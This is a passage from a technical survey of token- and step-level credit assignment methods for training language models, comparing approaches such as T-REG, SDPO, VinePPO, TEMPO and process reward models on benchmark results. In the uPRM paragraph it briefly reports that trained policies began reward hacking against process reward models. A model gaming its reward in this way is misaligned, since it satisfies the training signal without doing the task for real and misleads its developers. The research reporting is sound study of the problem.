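Zhou and colleagues tested T-REG and three other methods that use token-level information, RTO, SePO and TDPO, on two open models. The table gives win rates against older versions of GPT-4. The length-controlled rate corrects for the GPT-4 judge's tendency to favour long answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

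| Method | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval, length-controlled / raw | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 9B: AlpacaEval, length-controlled / raw | Gemma 2 9B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 / 25.3 | 22.3 | 51.1 / 38.1 | 40.8 |
| DPO | 47.0 / 46.0 | 35.9 | 68.9 / 66.9 | 58.6 |
| DPO with T-REG | 50.8 / 51.1 | 40.3 | 70.3 / 66.4 | 60.2 |
| SimPO | 52.5 / 47.1 | 33.1 | 73.5 / 70.7 | 63.0 |
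| SimPO with T-REG | 53.8 / 48.8 | 34.4 | 74.5 / 70.5 | 64.2 |
| RTO | 49.2 / 47.2 | 37.6 | 67.6 / 68.7 | 63.1 |
| TDPO, first version | 45.4 / 37.4 | 29.1 | 66.5 / 56.6 | 46.7 |
| TDPO, second version | 43.2 / 40.2 | 34.0 | 64.3 / 59.3 | 55.7 |
| SePO | 48.5 / 45.5 | 33.1 | Training failed | Training failed |

T-REG clearly improved DPO on Llama. On Gemma, the gains were under 2 points, and the raw AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly. RTO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO with T-REG on Arena-Hard with Gemma, but RTO requires a DPO run followed by PPO. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised both length-controlled scores more than adding T-REG to DPO did.

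Zhou and colleagues ran their ablations on Llama:

| Version | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 |
| Token scores from a DPO model | 49.8 | 36.9 |
| No pair weight $w$ | 48.0 | 35.1 |
| Imitating whole preferred responses in place of the token term | 46.0 | 32.7 |
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 |

DPO's update shrinks once the policy has learned a pair, and the weight $w$ shrinks the token term along with it. If the token term were not multiplied by $w$, it would keep its full strength. For a pair with $w = 0.05$, a token scoring −0.30 in the preferred response would then get a net update of 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 (in units of $\beta$), so an unreliable score would outweigh the preference label.

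Scores from a DPO model did nearly as well as T-REG's own on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard they gained only 1.0 point, compared with T-REG's 4.4. None of the ablations shuffled the scores among the tokens, the control that Hu and colleagues used for DATC, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on which tokens get which scores.

There is little direct evidence on that point. Zhou and colleagues show three selected examples. In one, the correct answer was one dog, and the policy trained with T-REG gave the wrong answer a negative reward, while the policy trained with DPO gave it a positive one. These are the trained policies' implicit rewards, so the examples don't test the prompt-based scores. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of quantitative results as a limitation and say they know of no benchmark for token-level rewards.

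T-REG also needs a reward model to judge between responses, although it doesn't need one to assign credit within a response. In its experiments, as in those for Se-DPO, an external reward model chose the preferred and rejected responses. T-REG used ArmoRM for this.

### Prompted scores against trained ones

An earlier method reached the opposite ranking of prompted and DPO-derived scores. *TIS-DPO* (2024) multiplies each token's implicit reward in the DPO loss by a weight. For a token in a preferred response, the weight is

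$$w_t = \exp\left(\mathrm{clip}\left(\log\frac{p_+}{p_-},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\right)\right)$$

and for a token in a rejected response the sign of the exponent is reversed. A token with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 gets a weight of 3 in a preferred response and 0.33 in a rejected one. T-REG would change the push on that token by an eighth at most.

In one version, $p_+$ and $p_-$ come from telling the model that it is a harmless or a harmful assistant. In another, they come from two additional models, one trained with DPO and the other with DPO on reversed labels. With Mistral 7B and a dataset of safety preferences, a safety classifier accepted 81.2% of responses after ordinary DPO, 80.1% with weights from prompts and 98.7% with weights from the two trained models.

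According to *TIS-DPO*, the prompted model's probabilities were less informative because other models wrote the responses in the dataset. On data that Llama 2 7B generated itself, the figures were 49.8% for DPO, 68.3% with prompts and 81.3% with trained models. T-REG's responses also came from the model that scored them, which may partly explain why it did better with prompts.

Strong weights can also do a lot of harm when they are wrong. In another test with Llama 2, only 21% of responses were safe with random weights, compared with 74.9% with equal weights.

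### When the ratio measures credit

Under one condition, a ratio of two probabilities is a proper measure of credit. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, set it out for tasks where a response either succeeds or fails. Let $q_1(a\mid s)$ be the probability of token $a$ among continuations of $s$ that go on to succeed, and $q_0(a\mid s)$ its probability among those that fail. Bayes' rule then gives

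$$\log\frac{q_1(a\mid s)}{q_0(a\mid s)} = \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{success}\mid s,a) - \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{success}\mid s), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose half of all continuations succeed, and 80% of those that start with $a$ do. The ratio is then 4, and both sides equal 1.39. T-REG's formula would turn this ratio into a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is how much the token raises the chance of success. If the starting chance were not 50%, the score would differ from the change in the chance of success but have the same sign.

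The method depends on the two prompts reproducing the model's real successes and failures. A model asked for a worse answer may ramble or contradict itself, while its real mistakes are fluent and confident. The ratio of token probabilities under the two prompts would then measure a difference in style. *TIS-DPO*'s self-generated data suited the method because the model had written the good and bad responses under contrasting prompts.

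### Feedback in place of instructions

Several methods from 2026 give the model information it lacked when it wrote the response, such as an error message or a correct solution, whereas the words "better" and "worse" add nothing about the question. The model then scores its own tokens again with that information, and training moves it towards the resulting probabilities. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation because distillation trains one model to match another's probabilities, and here one model serves as both.

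Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). With feedback $f$, the signal for token $a$ is

$$A_t(a) = \log\frac{\pi(a\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the policy answers *Sydney* one time in three and *Canberra* two times in three, and being told that Sydney is wrong changes these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.98. *Sydney* then gets a reward of −2.8 and *Canberra* gets 0.39. SDPO trains on both, even if the policy wrote only *Sydney*, because it compares the probabilities of all candidate tokens at each position.

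In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The negative scores were on the mistaken tokens, although the feedback contained no corrected code.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The gains were larger for larger models, which are better at using information in a prompt.

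For science questions and tool use, the only outside signal was whether an answer was right, so SDPO used a correct answer from the same batch as feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher on biology with both models tested.

SDPO adds one forward pass per response, which takes much less time than generating the response. For stability, Hübotter and colleagues scored the tokens with a version of the policy that changes more slowly, which requires keeping a second set of weights.

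Their experiments used tasks with checkable answers, where software can produce the feedback. A person or another model would have to write the feedback for preferences about tone or helpfulness. More feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. SDPO scored 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% with the task prompt alone.

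### What happens when the scores miss

Nguyen and colleagues tested a two-sided ratio similar to the one T-REG uses, but on competition mathematics. For each solution by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. Each token's score was the log-ratio of its probabilities given the two explanations.

The token scores, averaged over each solution, were higher for a correct solution than for an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. A separate language model given the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the information was there but didn't show up in the token probabilities.

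GRPO with outcome rewards alone solved 64.2% of problems on AIME 2025. Nguyen and colleagues tried five ways of adding the token scores to it, with various limits on the scores' size, and accuracy fell to between 24.2% and 33.9%. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens where the model was least certain received 57% to 71% of the total token signal.

The same ranking test gave a very different result for Qwen3-8B on biology questions. The added information was the correct answer, and the average score ranked correct responses above incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time. SDPO raised accuracy by about 27 points over the starting model. The two experiments differ in model, subject, feedback and training method, so they don't prove that the test predicts success. But the test takes little compute, and a developer can run it before training.

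The scores can be misleading partly because a model given the solution no longer needs to work the problem out. In *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026), tokens that express deliberation get strongly negative scores and tokens that take shortcuts get strongly positive ones. Training on such scores could discourage the reasoning the policy needs when it doesn't have the solution.

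Other teams have found that the scores depend little on correctness. Nguyen and colleagues report that Harne and colleagues (2026) found much of the training signal on punctuation and common function words. Ichihara and colleagues (2026) kept much of the benefit of self-distillation even when the model read a corrupted solution to a different problem, so some of the improvement must come from something other than finding the mistakes in a particular response.

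### Letting the reward choose the direction

Self-Conditioned GRPO (SC-GRPO) uses the second prompt only to decide how much each token matters. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, have the policy write eight solutions to each problem and check the final answers. The policy then rereads each solution with another of its own correct solutions in the prompt. If $D_t$ is the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities with and without that example, the token's weight is

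$$f_t = \frac{D_t}{D_t + c}$$

where $c$ is usually the 75th percentile of $D_t$ in the batch. GRPO's signal for the whole solution is multiplied by $f_t$ at each token. With the probabilities from the SDPO example, $D_t$ at the city is 0.32. If $c$ were 0.05, the city would get a weight of 0.87, and the other tokens, whose probabilities don't change, would get 0. The weight is the same whether the policy wrote *Sydney* or *Canberra*, and the outcome reward determines whether the chosen city becomes more or less probable.

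Shan and colleagues argue that matching the probabilities directly is a mistake when there are several correct solutions. If one solution starts by factoring an equation and another by substituting, the policy learns an average of the two, which may not lead to either solution.

Across five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks, SC-GRPO averaged 47.4%, compared with 39.4% for GRPO and 41.6% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, SC-GRPO scored 43.2% and GRPO scored 39.6%. Five variants that instead added the divergence to the loss scored between 34.4% and 39.1%. Matching probabilities doesn't always do worse than GRPO, since SDPO scored 41.5% in the same set-up when restricted to the policy's own correct solutions. Using solutions written by stronger models gave scores of 16.8% to 22.9%, below the untrained model's 26.3%.

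Token weights explain only part of SC-GRPO's gain. When all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, GRPO provides no training signal. SC-GRPO instead gives a small bonus to solutions that differ from a randomly chosen one. Without this bonus, the LiveCodeBench score was 41.4%, so about half of the improvement over GRPO came from the bonus.

The weights also failed in groups with only one correct solution. When Shan and colleagues applied them to these groups, the score fell to 38.6% because that solution dominated the signal and the policy's outputs lost their variety. SC-GRPO uses ordinary GRPO for these groups and for groups where every solution is correct. The additional passes made each training step 2% to 13% longer.

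### Weights that settle on a few tokens

*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) argues that token signals can also degenerate because of how developers train the policy. Many save memory by training only a LoRA adapter, which keeps the policy close to its starting model. The gap between the two models' probabilities is then small at every token. Rescaling these gaps into weights that add up to 1 across a response can make the weights nearly equal or magnify meaningless differences.

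Lafuente-Mercado measured this with the effective-token ratio, $1/(T\sum_t w_t^2)$, where the weights $w_t$ sum to 1 over $T$ tokens. Equal weights give a ratio of 1. Weights based on the gap between the policy and its starting model gave 0.055, equivalent to about 28 equally weighted tokens in a 500-token response. Weights based on two other common signals, a token's improbability and the drop in uncertainty after it, gave 0.052 and 0.073.

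Adapter-Residual Credit Assignment (ARCA) instead runs the model with the adapter on and off, and weights each token by how much the model's internal representation of it changes. This spread the credit more widely, with a ratio of 0.334, but didn't improve accuracy. The model solved 59.0% of 200 mathematics problems with ARCA and 62.0% with equal weights, in a single training run each.

All seven runs used LoRA, so the experiment can't show that LoRA caused the concentration. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so weights based on improbability would favour a minority of tokens in a fully trained model too. Lafuente-Mercado did not test contrastive prompts. T-REG's scores should be less prone to this concentration because they come from changing the prompt of a frozen model. T-REG also doesn't rescale them within each response, so small differences stay small.

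## Token and step credit from sampled continuations

A developer can estimate a step's effect on a response by having the policy finish the response several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then comparing the outcomes. This doesn't require a credit-assignment model, but it does require generating a lot of text and having a way to score every attempt.

### From finished attempts to credit

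Let $s$ be a partial response, and let the policy complete it $K$ times, giving full responses $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$. The value of $s$ is their average reward, and a step's credit is the change in that average:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R\big(x, y^{(k)}\big), \qquad \hat A = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}})$$

In the running example, the policy answers Canberra two times in three. Of nine continuations of "The capital is", about six score 1 and three score −2, for an average of 0. Every continuation after *Sydney* scores −2, so its credit is −2 − 0 = −2, the same as with an accurate value model. Over a whole response, the credits add up to the final reward minus the estimate for the prompt alone.

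Zhang shows that comparisons between two sets of sampled continuations are right on average if both sets restart from the same state and share the same policy and scoring. Restarting is fairly easy with text, because the policy can take a partial response as input and continue it. However, this does not restore the exact internal state in which the policy first generated the partial response, and Zhang cites a 2026 result by Matteson that this can add noise to token-level estimates.

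Using few continuations also adds noise. If a response earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the chance of success is 50%, the average of eight continuations has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.25. A step that raises the chance from 50% to 60% should receive a credit of 0.1, which would be too small to distinguish from that noise. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point.

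### Why the methods stop at steps

Suppose a 600-token response has ten equal steps, and the policy samples eight continuations after each of the first nine. If each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, each one after the first step has 540 tokens, each one after the second has 480, and so on down to 60 after the ninth.

| Continuations after | Points | Additional tokens | Multiple of the response |
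|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first 9 steps | 9 | 21,600 | 36 |
| Each of the first 599 tokens | 599 | about 1.44 million | about 2,400 |

If a response is divided into $N$ equal steps, sampling $K$ continuations after each step except the last generates $K(N-1)/2$ times as many additional tokens as the response contains. Sampling after every token would also waste most of the computation, because a token that the policy was almost certain to write can hardly change the expected outcome.

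Sampling continuations for a long response takes a lot of compute, even when done per step. Zhang reports that responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 average about 23,000 tokens on competition problems from AIME 2025. With 60-token steps, sampling eight continuations per step would generate roughly 35 million tokens for one response.

### Labelling steps in advance

One way to limit the computation is to sample continuations once, use the results to label each step, and train a process reward model on those labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes Math-Shepherd, the best-known method of this kind, as labelling each step by its potential to lead to a correct final answer. The policy can then change without new continuations being sampled, but the labels still reflect how the original model tended to finish solutions.

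A step's potential can differ from its correctness. Suppose a labelling program marks a step as good if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the model corrects a certain mistake in 20% of continuations, the program will mark the mistaken step as good 83% of the time. On a hard problem where only 5% of continuations from a sound step reach the right answer, the program will mark that step as bad 66% of the time.

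*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports ProcessBench scores for models trained on different labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and 56.5 when trained on the human labels in PRM800K. ProcessBench measures whether steps are correct, which puts labels based on a step's potential, such as Math-Shepherd's, at a disadvantage.

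### Doing without step labels

FreePRM replaces the continuations with a much cruder guess. It labels every step of a solution as right if the final answer is right, and every step as wrong otherwise. Many of these labels are false, so the model divides its probability for each step among three options: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a buffer for uncertain cases ($p^b$). For a step labelled right, the loss is

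$$-\log\big(p^r + \beta\, p^b\big), \qquad \beta \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p^b)$$

where $\beta$ is 1 with probability $p^b$ and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a doubtful step 0.2 for right, 0.5 for the buffer and 0.3 for wrong, the loss is 0.36 when the buffer counts and 1.61 when it doesn't. Sun and colleagues made $\beta$ random because the model could otherwise put everything in the buffer and learn nothing. Their proof that this prevents such a collapse is unconvincing, since its own derivative shows the expected loss falling as the buffer grows.

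FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench using the same problems and solutions as Math-Shepherd but none of its step labels. Most of the gain seems to come from the last step, where the final answer is a fairly reliable label. In tests on a fifth of the data, the random buffer raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3, while tripling the weight of the last step without the buffer raised it to 49.1. Training on twice as much data then lowered the score to 41.7, so differences of a few points may mean little. FreePRM recognises correct solutions much better than it locates errors. On the two hardest sets of problems, it found the first wrong step in about 27% of wrong solutions.

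Gadetsky and colleagues dispense with the final answers too. Their unsupervised process reward model (uPRM) starts from the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to a plus or minus sign after each step. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are those probabilities, the score for the hypothesis that step $j$ is the first wrong one is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

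Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.4 after the second. The score is log 0.1 = −2.3 for a first error in step 1, log 0.9 + log 0.6 = −0.6 for a first error in step 2, and log 0.9 + log 0.4 = −1.0 for no error, so the best guess is that the first error is in step 2.

uPRM scores several solutions in one prompt, so that each set of marks serves as an example for the next, and then trains an adapted copy of the model to choose the positions with the highest joint score. The training solutions came from PRM800K, without the labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a model trained on the human labels.

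| Source of the training signal | Base model | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd's labels) | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 28.9 |
| Final answers (FreePRM) | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 53.0 |
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 56.5 |
| None, scoring one solution at a time without training | Qwen2.5 14B | 37.2 |
| The model's own joint scores (uPRM) | Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4 |

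These differences nearly disappear when the reward models only have to choose the best of eight solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten process reward models on this task, including uPRM, Math-Shepherd's own model and two implicit process reward models. Their average accuracy across three benchmarks ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%, with 60.1% for uPRM and 60.4% for Math-Shepherd. Perfect selection would have reached 69.1%.

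The differences between the models were clearer in reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.2% on the same benchmarks after training on checked answers and 47.3% after training on uPRM's step rewards. With a reward model trained on the human labels, it reached 45.8% before reward hacking began. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy began reward hacking within 50 iterations when trained with the human-label model, while training with uPRM ran to the end. However, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy did learn to exploit uPRM.

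### Fresh continuations for every response

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) avoids outdated labels by sampling continuations from the current policy throughout training. It replaces PPO's value model with values estimated from nine continuations at each step of a mathematical solution, and all tokens in a step get the same credit. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

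To measure accuracy, they ran 256 continuations from each partial solution and treated the average as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems, the average of nine continuations was within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, while PPO's value model improved only gradually to 65%. For most of training, the value model was little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps. Its errors grew later in a solution, while the errors of the sampled estimates shrank because nearly all the policy's continuations from those later points ended the same way.

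In one of their examples, the policy had to find $g(4)$ from a formula for $g(f(x))$. It set $x$ to 4 when it should have set $f(x)$ to 4. That step got −0.6 and every other step got 0. In another, the policy rewrote 2 as 14/7 and then added two fractions. Both steps were correct, but they got −0.3 and 0.4. Sampling noise may explain part of this, because both credits depend on the estimate made between the two steps. An unlucky batch of continuations from that point would lower the first credit and raise the second.

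| Policy | PPO, time per training step | VinePPO, time per training step | VinePPO's time to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | About a third of PPO's |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | About two thirds of PPO's |

The slowdown is much smaller than the token counts suggest, because a GPU can generate many continuations at once and the policy doesn't train on them. Dropping the value model also freed 112 GB of memory for the larger policy. The smaller model's accuracy rose as Kazemnejad and colleagues increased the number of continuations per step from one to three and then nine, and training converged fastest with nine.

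VinePPO changes both the value estimates and the credit formula, though Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better value estimates. PPO worked best for them at $\lambda = 1$, so its credit depended on the final outcome. VinePPO uses the change in value over a single step, which excludes luck in later steps.

### Segments at the points of doubt

Many steps in a solution contain no real decision, although steps are a convenient unit. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, instead divide the solution into segments that each contain five tokens to which the policy gave a low probability. They estimate the value at each boundary from nine continuations, and give a segment's credit only to its low-probability tokens. In the Sydney answer, the policy gave a high probability to every word except *Sydney*, so that word would get all the credit.

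With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, this method reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. But GRPO rose to 53.6% when it also trained only on the uncertain tokens. That restriction therefore accounts for up to 7.9 of the 11 points, and it requires no continuations. Segments with 100 uncertain tokens did much worse than segments with five, but segments with two did only slightly better, which suggests that going down to single tokens would bring little improvement for the extra sampling.

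For longer solutions, Guo, Xu and colleagues use a tree so that the policy can train on every continuation. On GSM8K, the policy generates six openings of 30 tokens, six 30-token extensions of each opening, and six endings for each extension, which gives 216 full solutions. If each solution had 120 tokens, the tree would take 14,220 tokens, compared with 25,920 for separate solutions. However, the estimates are uneven because an opening's value averages 36 outcomes, an extension's averages six, and an ending's depends on only one.

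They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a tree. On 500 MATH problems, it solved 73.6% within a limit of 2,000 tokens, against 62.0% for GRPO. The gap narrowed to 82.8% against 75.2% at 4,000 tokens, and to 84.8% against 84.0% at 32,000. The policy had mostly learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but a smaller achievement than solving more problems.

### Reusing the group that GRPO already samples

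TEMPO generates no additional text. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, observe that the responses GRPO samples for a prompt already form a tree wherever they begin with the same words. The value of a partial response is the average reward of all responses in the group that start with it. Token $t$ of response $i$ then gets

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\text{std}(r)}\Big[r_i - \text{mean}(r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\Big]$$

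The first two terms in the brackets are GRPO's usual signal. If four of six responses name Canberra and two name Sydney, the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.41. GRPO gives every token in a Sydney answer −1.4. TEMPO doubles this to −2.8 for the token *Sydney* and leaves the other tokens unchanged.

The example favours the method because its answers differ in only one word. Once a response diverges from all the others, its value stays equal to its own reward, so later tokens get only GRPO's signal. If one solution opens with "Let" and the others with "We", and the first makes an arithmetic slip 300 tokens later, the additional penalty falls on "Let". Tran and colleagues found that words such as "let", "find" and "suppose" were common where mathematical solutions branched. They interpret these as choices of strategy, though some may only be choices of wording.

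TEMPO nevertheless did better than GRPO in all the main tests. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its accuracy was 91.0% against GRPO's 87.6% on MATH, and 79.2% against 76.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast, respectively. The size of the gain is less certain. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH, TEMPO led by 4.6 points in the main results, which used six responses per prompt, but by only 0.5 to 2 points in a separate experiment with three to nine responses.

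### When there is no answer to check

VinePPO, segment policy optimization and TEMPO were all applied to problems with known answers. A program can check a final answer with very little compute, and a reward of 0 or 1 limits the noise because the variance of a single outcome can't exceed 0.25. Guo, Xu and colleagues give this low variance as the reason four or nine continuations are enough.

In preference learning, a reward model has to score every continuation. The ten-step response above would need 72 scores on top of the 21,600 tokens. TEMPO would need no extra scores, because GRPO already scores each response in the group. The other methods would need them, but they score full continuations, so they avoid RED's problem of scoring unfinished text.

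The scores also have no fixed range. In the running example, the variance of a single outcome before the city is named is 2, eight times the maximum for a checked answer. An average of eight continuations has a standard deviation of 0.5. That is precise enough to detect a blunder that scores 3 points below the right city, but not a slightly awkward sentence that lowers the score by 0.1. More continuations would reduce this noise, but not the reward model's errors.

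## Comparing the methods on accuracy and cost

Most papers compare a new method with a few baselines using one model, one set of data and one judge, so readers can't compare scores across papers. For this reason, Zhang's survey of 69 papers up to July 2026 does not rank the methods. Only one of the 15 reasoning papers that the survey audited in detail reported repeated training runs.

Experiments that compare several methods on the same test are more informative. Researchers check whether the scores locate the first mistake in a solution, identify the better of two partial responses, match labels on parts of a response, or lead to a better policy.

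### Finding the first wrong step

Nikulkov tested several methods on ProcessBench by measuring how much each step changed a method's score and marking the step wrong if the change fell below a threshold. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the percentage of first errors found and the percentage of correct solutions recognised, so it stays close to the lower figure. A scorer that finds 30% of the first errors and recognises 90% of the correct solutions gets an F1 of 45.

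The table gives F1 scores from Nikulkov's comparison. The "other three" column averages the published scores on the three harder sets of problems.

| Model | Training labels | GSM8K | Other three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, Llama 8B | Final answers | 68.9 | 36.9 | 44.9 |
| Implicit process reward model, Llama 8B | Final answers | 72.1 | 33.6 | 43.2 |
| The same, scored without its reference model | Final answers | 57.7 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
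| ABC, Llama 8B | Final answers | 38.5 | 20.1 | 24.7 |
| TCRM, Llama 8B | General preferences | 30.1 | 21.3 | 23.7 |
| RLHFlow, Llama 8B (Mistral data) | Steps | 50.4 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| Skywork-PRM 7B | Steps | 70.8 | 32.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, PRM800K | Steps, by people | 68.2 | 52.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | Steps | 82.4 | 70.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | Steps | 87.3 | 75.3 | 78.3 |

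The first four rows are the like-for-like comparison, since the models are the same size and were trained on the same mathematical data. TCRM averaged 1.7 points higher than the implicit model. However, Nikulkov chose each model's threshold to maximise its score on GSM8K, which then counted towards the average. On the other three sets, the implicit model scored slightly higher than TCRM when used without its reference model. The two methods therefore seem about equally accurate.

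ABC did much worse than TCRM, although Nikulkov applied it to the same network. The changes in that network's score located errors far better than its attention weights did. The comparison is slightly unfair to ABC, because TCRM's training directly shapes the intermediate scores but not the attention weights.

The base model probably matters a great deal, as step labels and model size don't explain the whole gap between 44.9 and 78.3. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 73.5, only 4.8 points below the 72-billion-parameter version. The RLHFlow model was trained on step labels and has a Llama base of the same size as TCRM's, but it scored 28.4. FreePRM learned from final answers, as TCRM did, but started from Qwen2.5-Math 7B and scored 53.0.

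Human step labels are not necessarily the best available for mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM series as automated supervision, with labels filtered by consensus. The 7-billion-parameter model in that series beat the one trained on PRM800K's human labels by 17 points.

As in the tests of uPRM, differences on ProcessBench mostly disappear when models are only used to choose between solutions. The RLHFlow model came within 1.3 points of the best implicit model in the selection test by Yuan and colleagues, but was about 15 points behind an implicit model of the same kind on ProcessBench. A model can apparently detect that a solution is wrong without locating the error.

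For preference learning, the most relevant row may be the TCRM model trained on general preferences. It scored only 23.7, so training on preferences does not by itself make a model good at detecting mathematical errors. But ProcessBench doesn't test tone or helpfulness, where such a model might do better. It also evaluates steps rather than tokens, so a model could assign the entire penalty for a wrong step to its full stop and still get a perfect score.

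### Ranking half-finished and finished responses

TCRM's main test, picking the better of two responses from only the first half of each, applies to ordinary preferences. Implicit reward models got 74% to 80% of these pairs right, while most ordinary reward models were close to chance. On whole responses, the ordinary models did better, ranking 84% to 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 78% to 84% for the implicit ones.

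The implicit models also gained less from size. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, whole-response accuracy rose by 9.6 points for ordinary reward models, but only by 4.4 for implicit ones. Results on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, show a similar pattern:

| Base model | Ordinary | Implicit | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.4 | 35.5 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.7 | 42.1 | 37.2 |
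| Qwen3 8B | 47.4 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 52.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.2 | 54.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.4 | 52.0 | 74.4 |

On these unfamiliar prompts, the implicit reward did better than an ordinary reward model with small models but about 20 points worse with the two largest. This is a serious drawback for methods that take their token rewards from a DPO model. Better tuning might narrow the gap, since Nikulkov trained the implicit models with different software from the rest because DPO was unstable in the software chosen first. Another caveat is that the comparison comes from the developer of TCRM.

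A scorer could rank first halves correctly because one response opens in a more careful style, regardless of how it divides the credit among the tokens in that opening. The highest achievable accuracy on this test is also unknown, because people may have preferred a response entirely for its second half.

*Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) extends the idea beyond the midpoint with a measure called AuTRC. It compares a model's prediction at every token with the ground truth and takes the area under the resulting curve. Positions are percentages of the response, so long and short responses count equally. AuTRC avoids the arbitrary choice of the halfway point, but it still measures the running prediction, not the credit for each token.

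### Checking individual tokens

The most direct test of a token-level scorer is how well it agrees with labels on words or spans. But if 90% of the tokens are neutral, a scorer that labels every token neutral will match 90% of the labels. Separate figures for good and bad tokens, like those for Text2Grad, are therefore more useful than a single percentage like TLCR's, although they still depend on the annotator.

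Researchers can test token-level scores without annotators by using texts that differ at a known place. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes such a test for prompt-based scores. One prompt told Llama 3.1 8B that the user's time profile was "morning", and the other left the profile empty. The test texts were nearly identical, except that one mentioned spaghetti and the other pancakes. The difference between the two prompts' token probabilities changed mainly at the swapped food, as it should. However, a preference for breakfast food is much easier to locate than a subtle factual error, and the test did not use the better-or-worse prompts that T-REG uses.

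Single examples, each supporting the argument it accompanies, have given opposite impressions of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that planted errors in a summary stood out from the surrounding tokens. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of answers to a number puzzle in which DPO's rewards were nearly uniform, although a few wrong tokens, such as "13", got lower rewards.

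A benchmark for token-level rewards would make these methods easier to compare, but Zhou and colleagues, who developed T-REG, knew of none in 2024, and Zhang still reported no standard benchmark for credit assignment in 2026. One possible starting point is MT-RewardTree, which, according to Zheng and colleagues, automatically generates token-level preference pairs for machine translation. But an automatic evaluator also labels the better token in each pair, so a benchmark built from these pairs would include the evaluator's mistakes.

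Part of the difficulty is that a token has no single correct credit. Zhang proposes measuring credit by replacing the token and letting the policy finish the response both ways:

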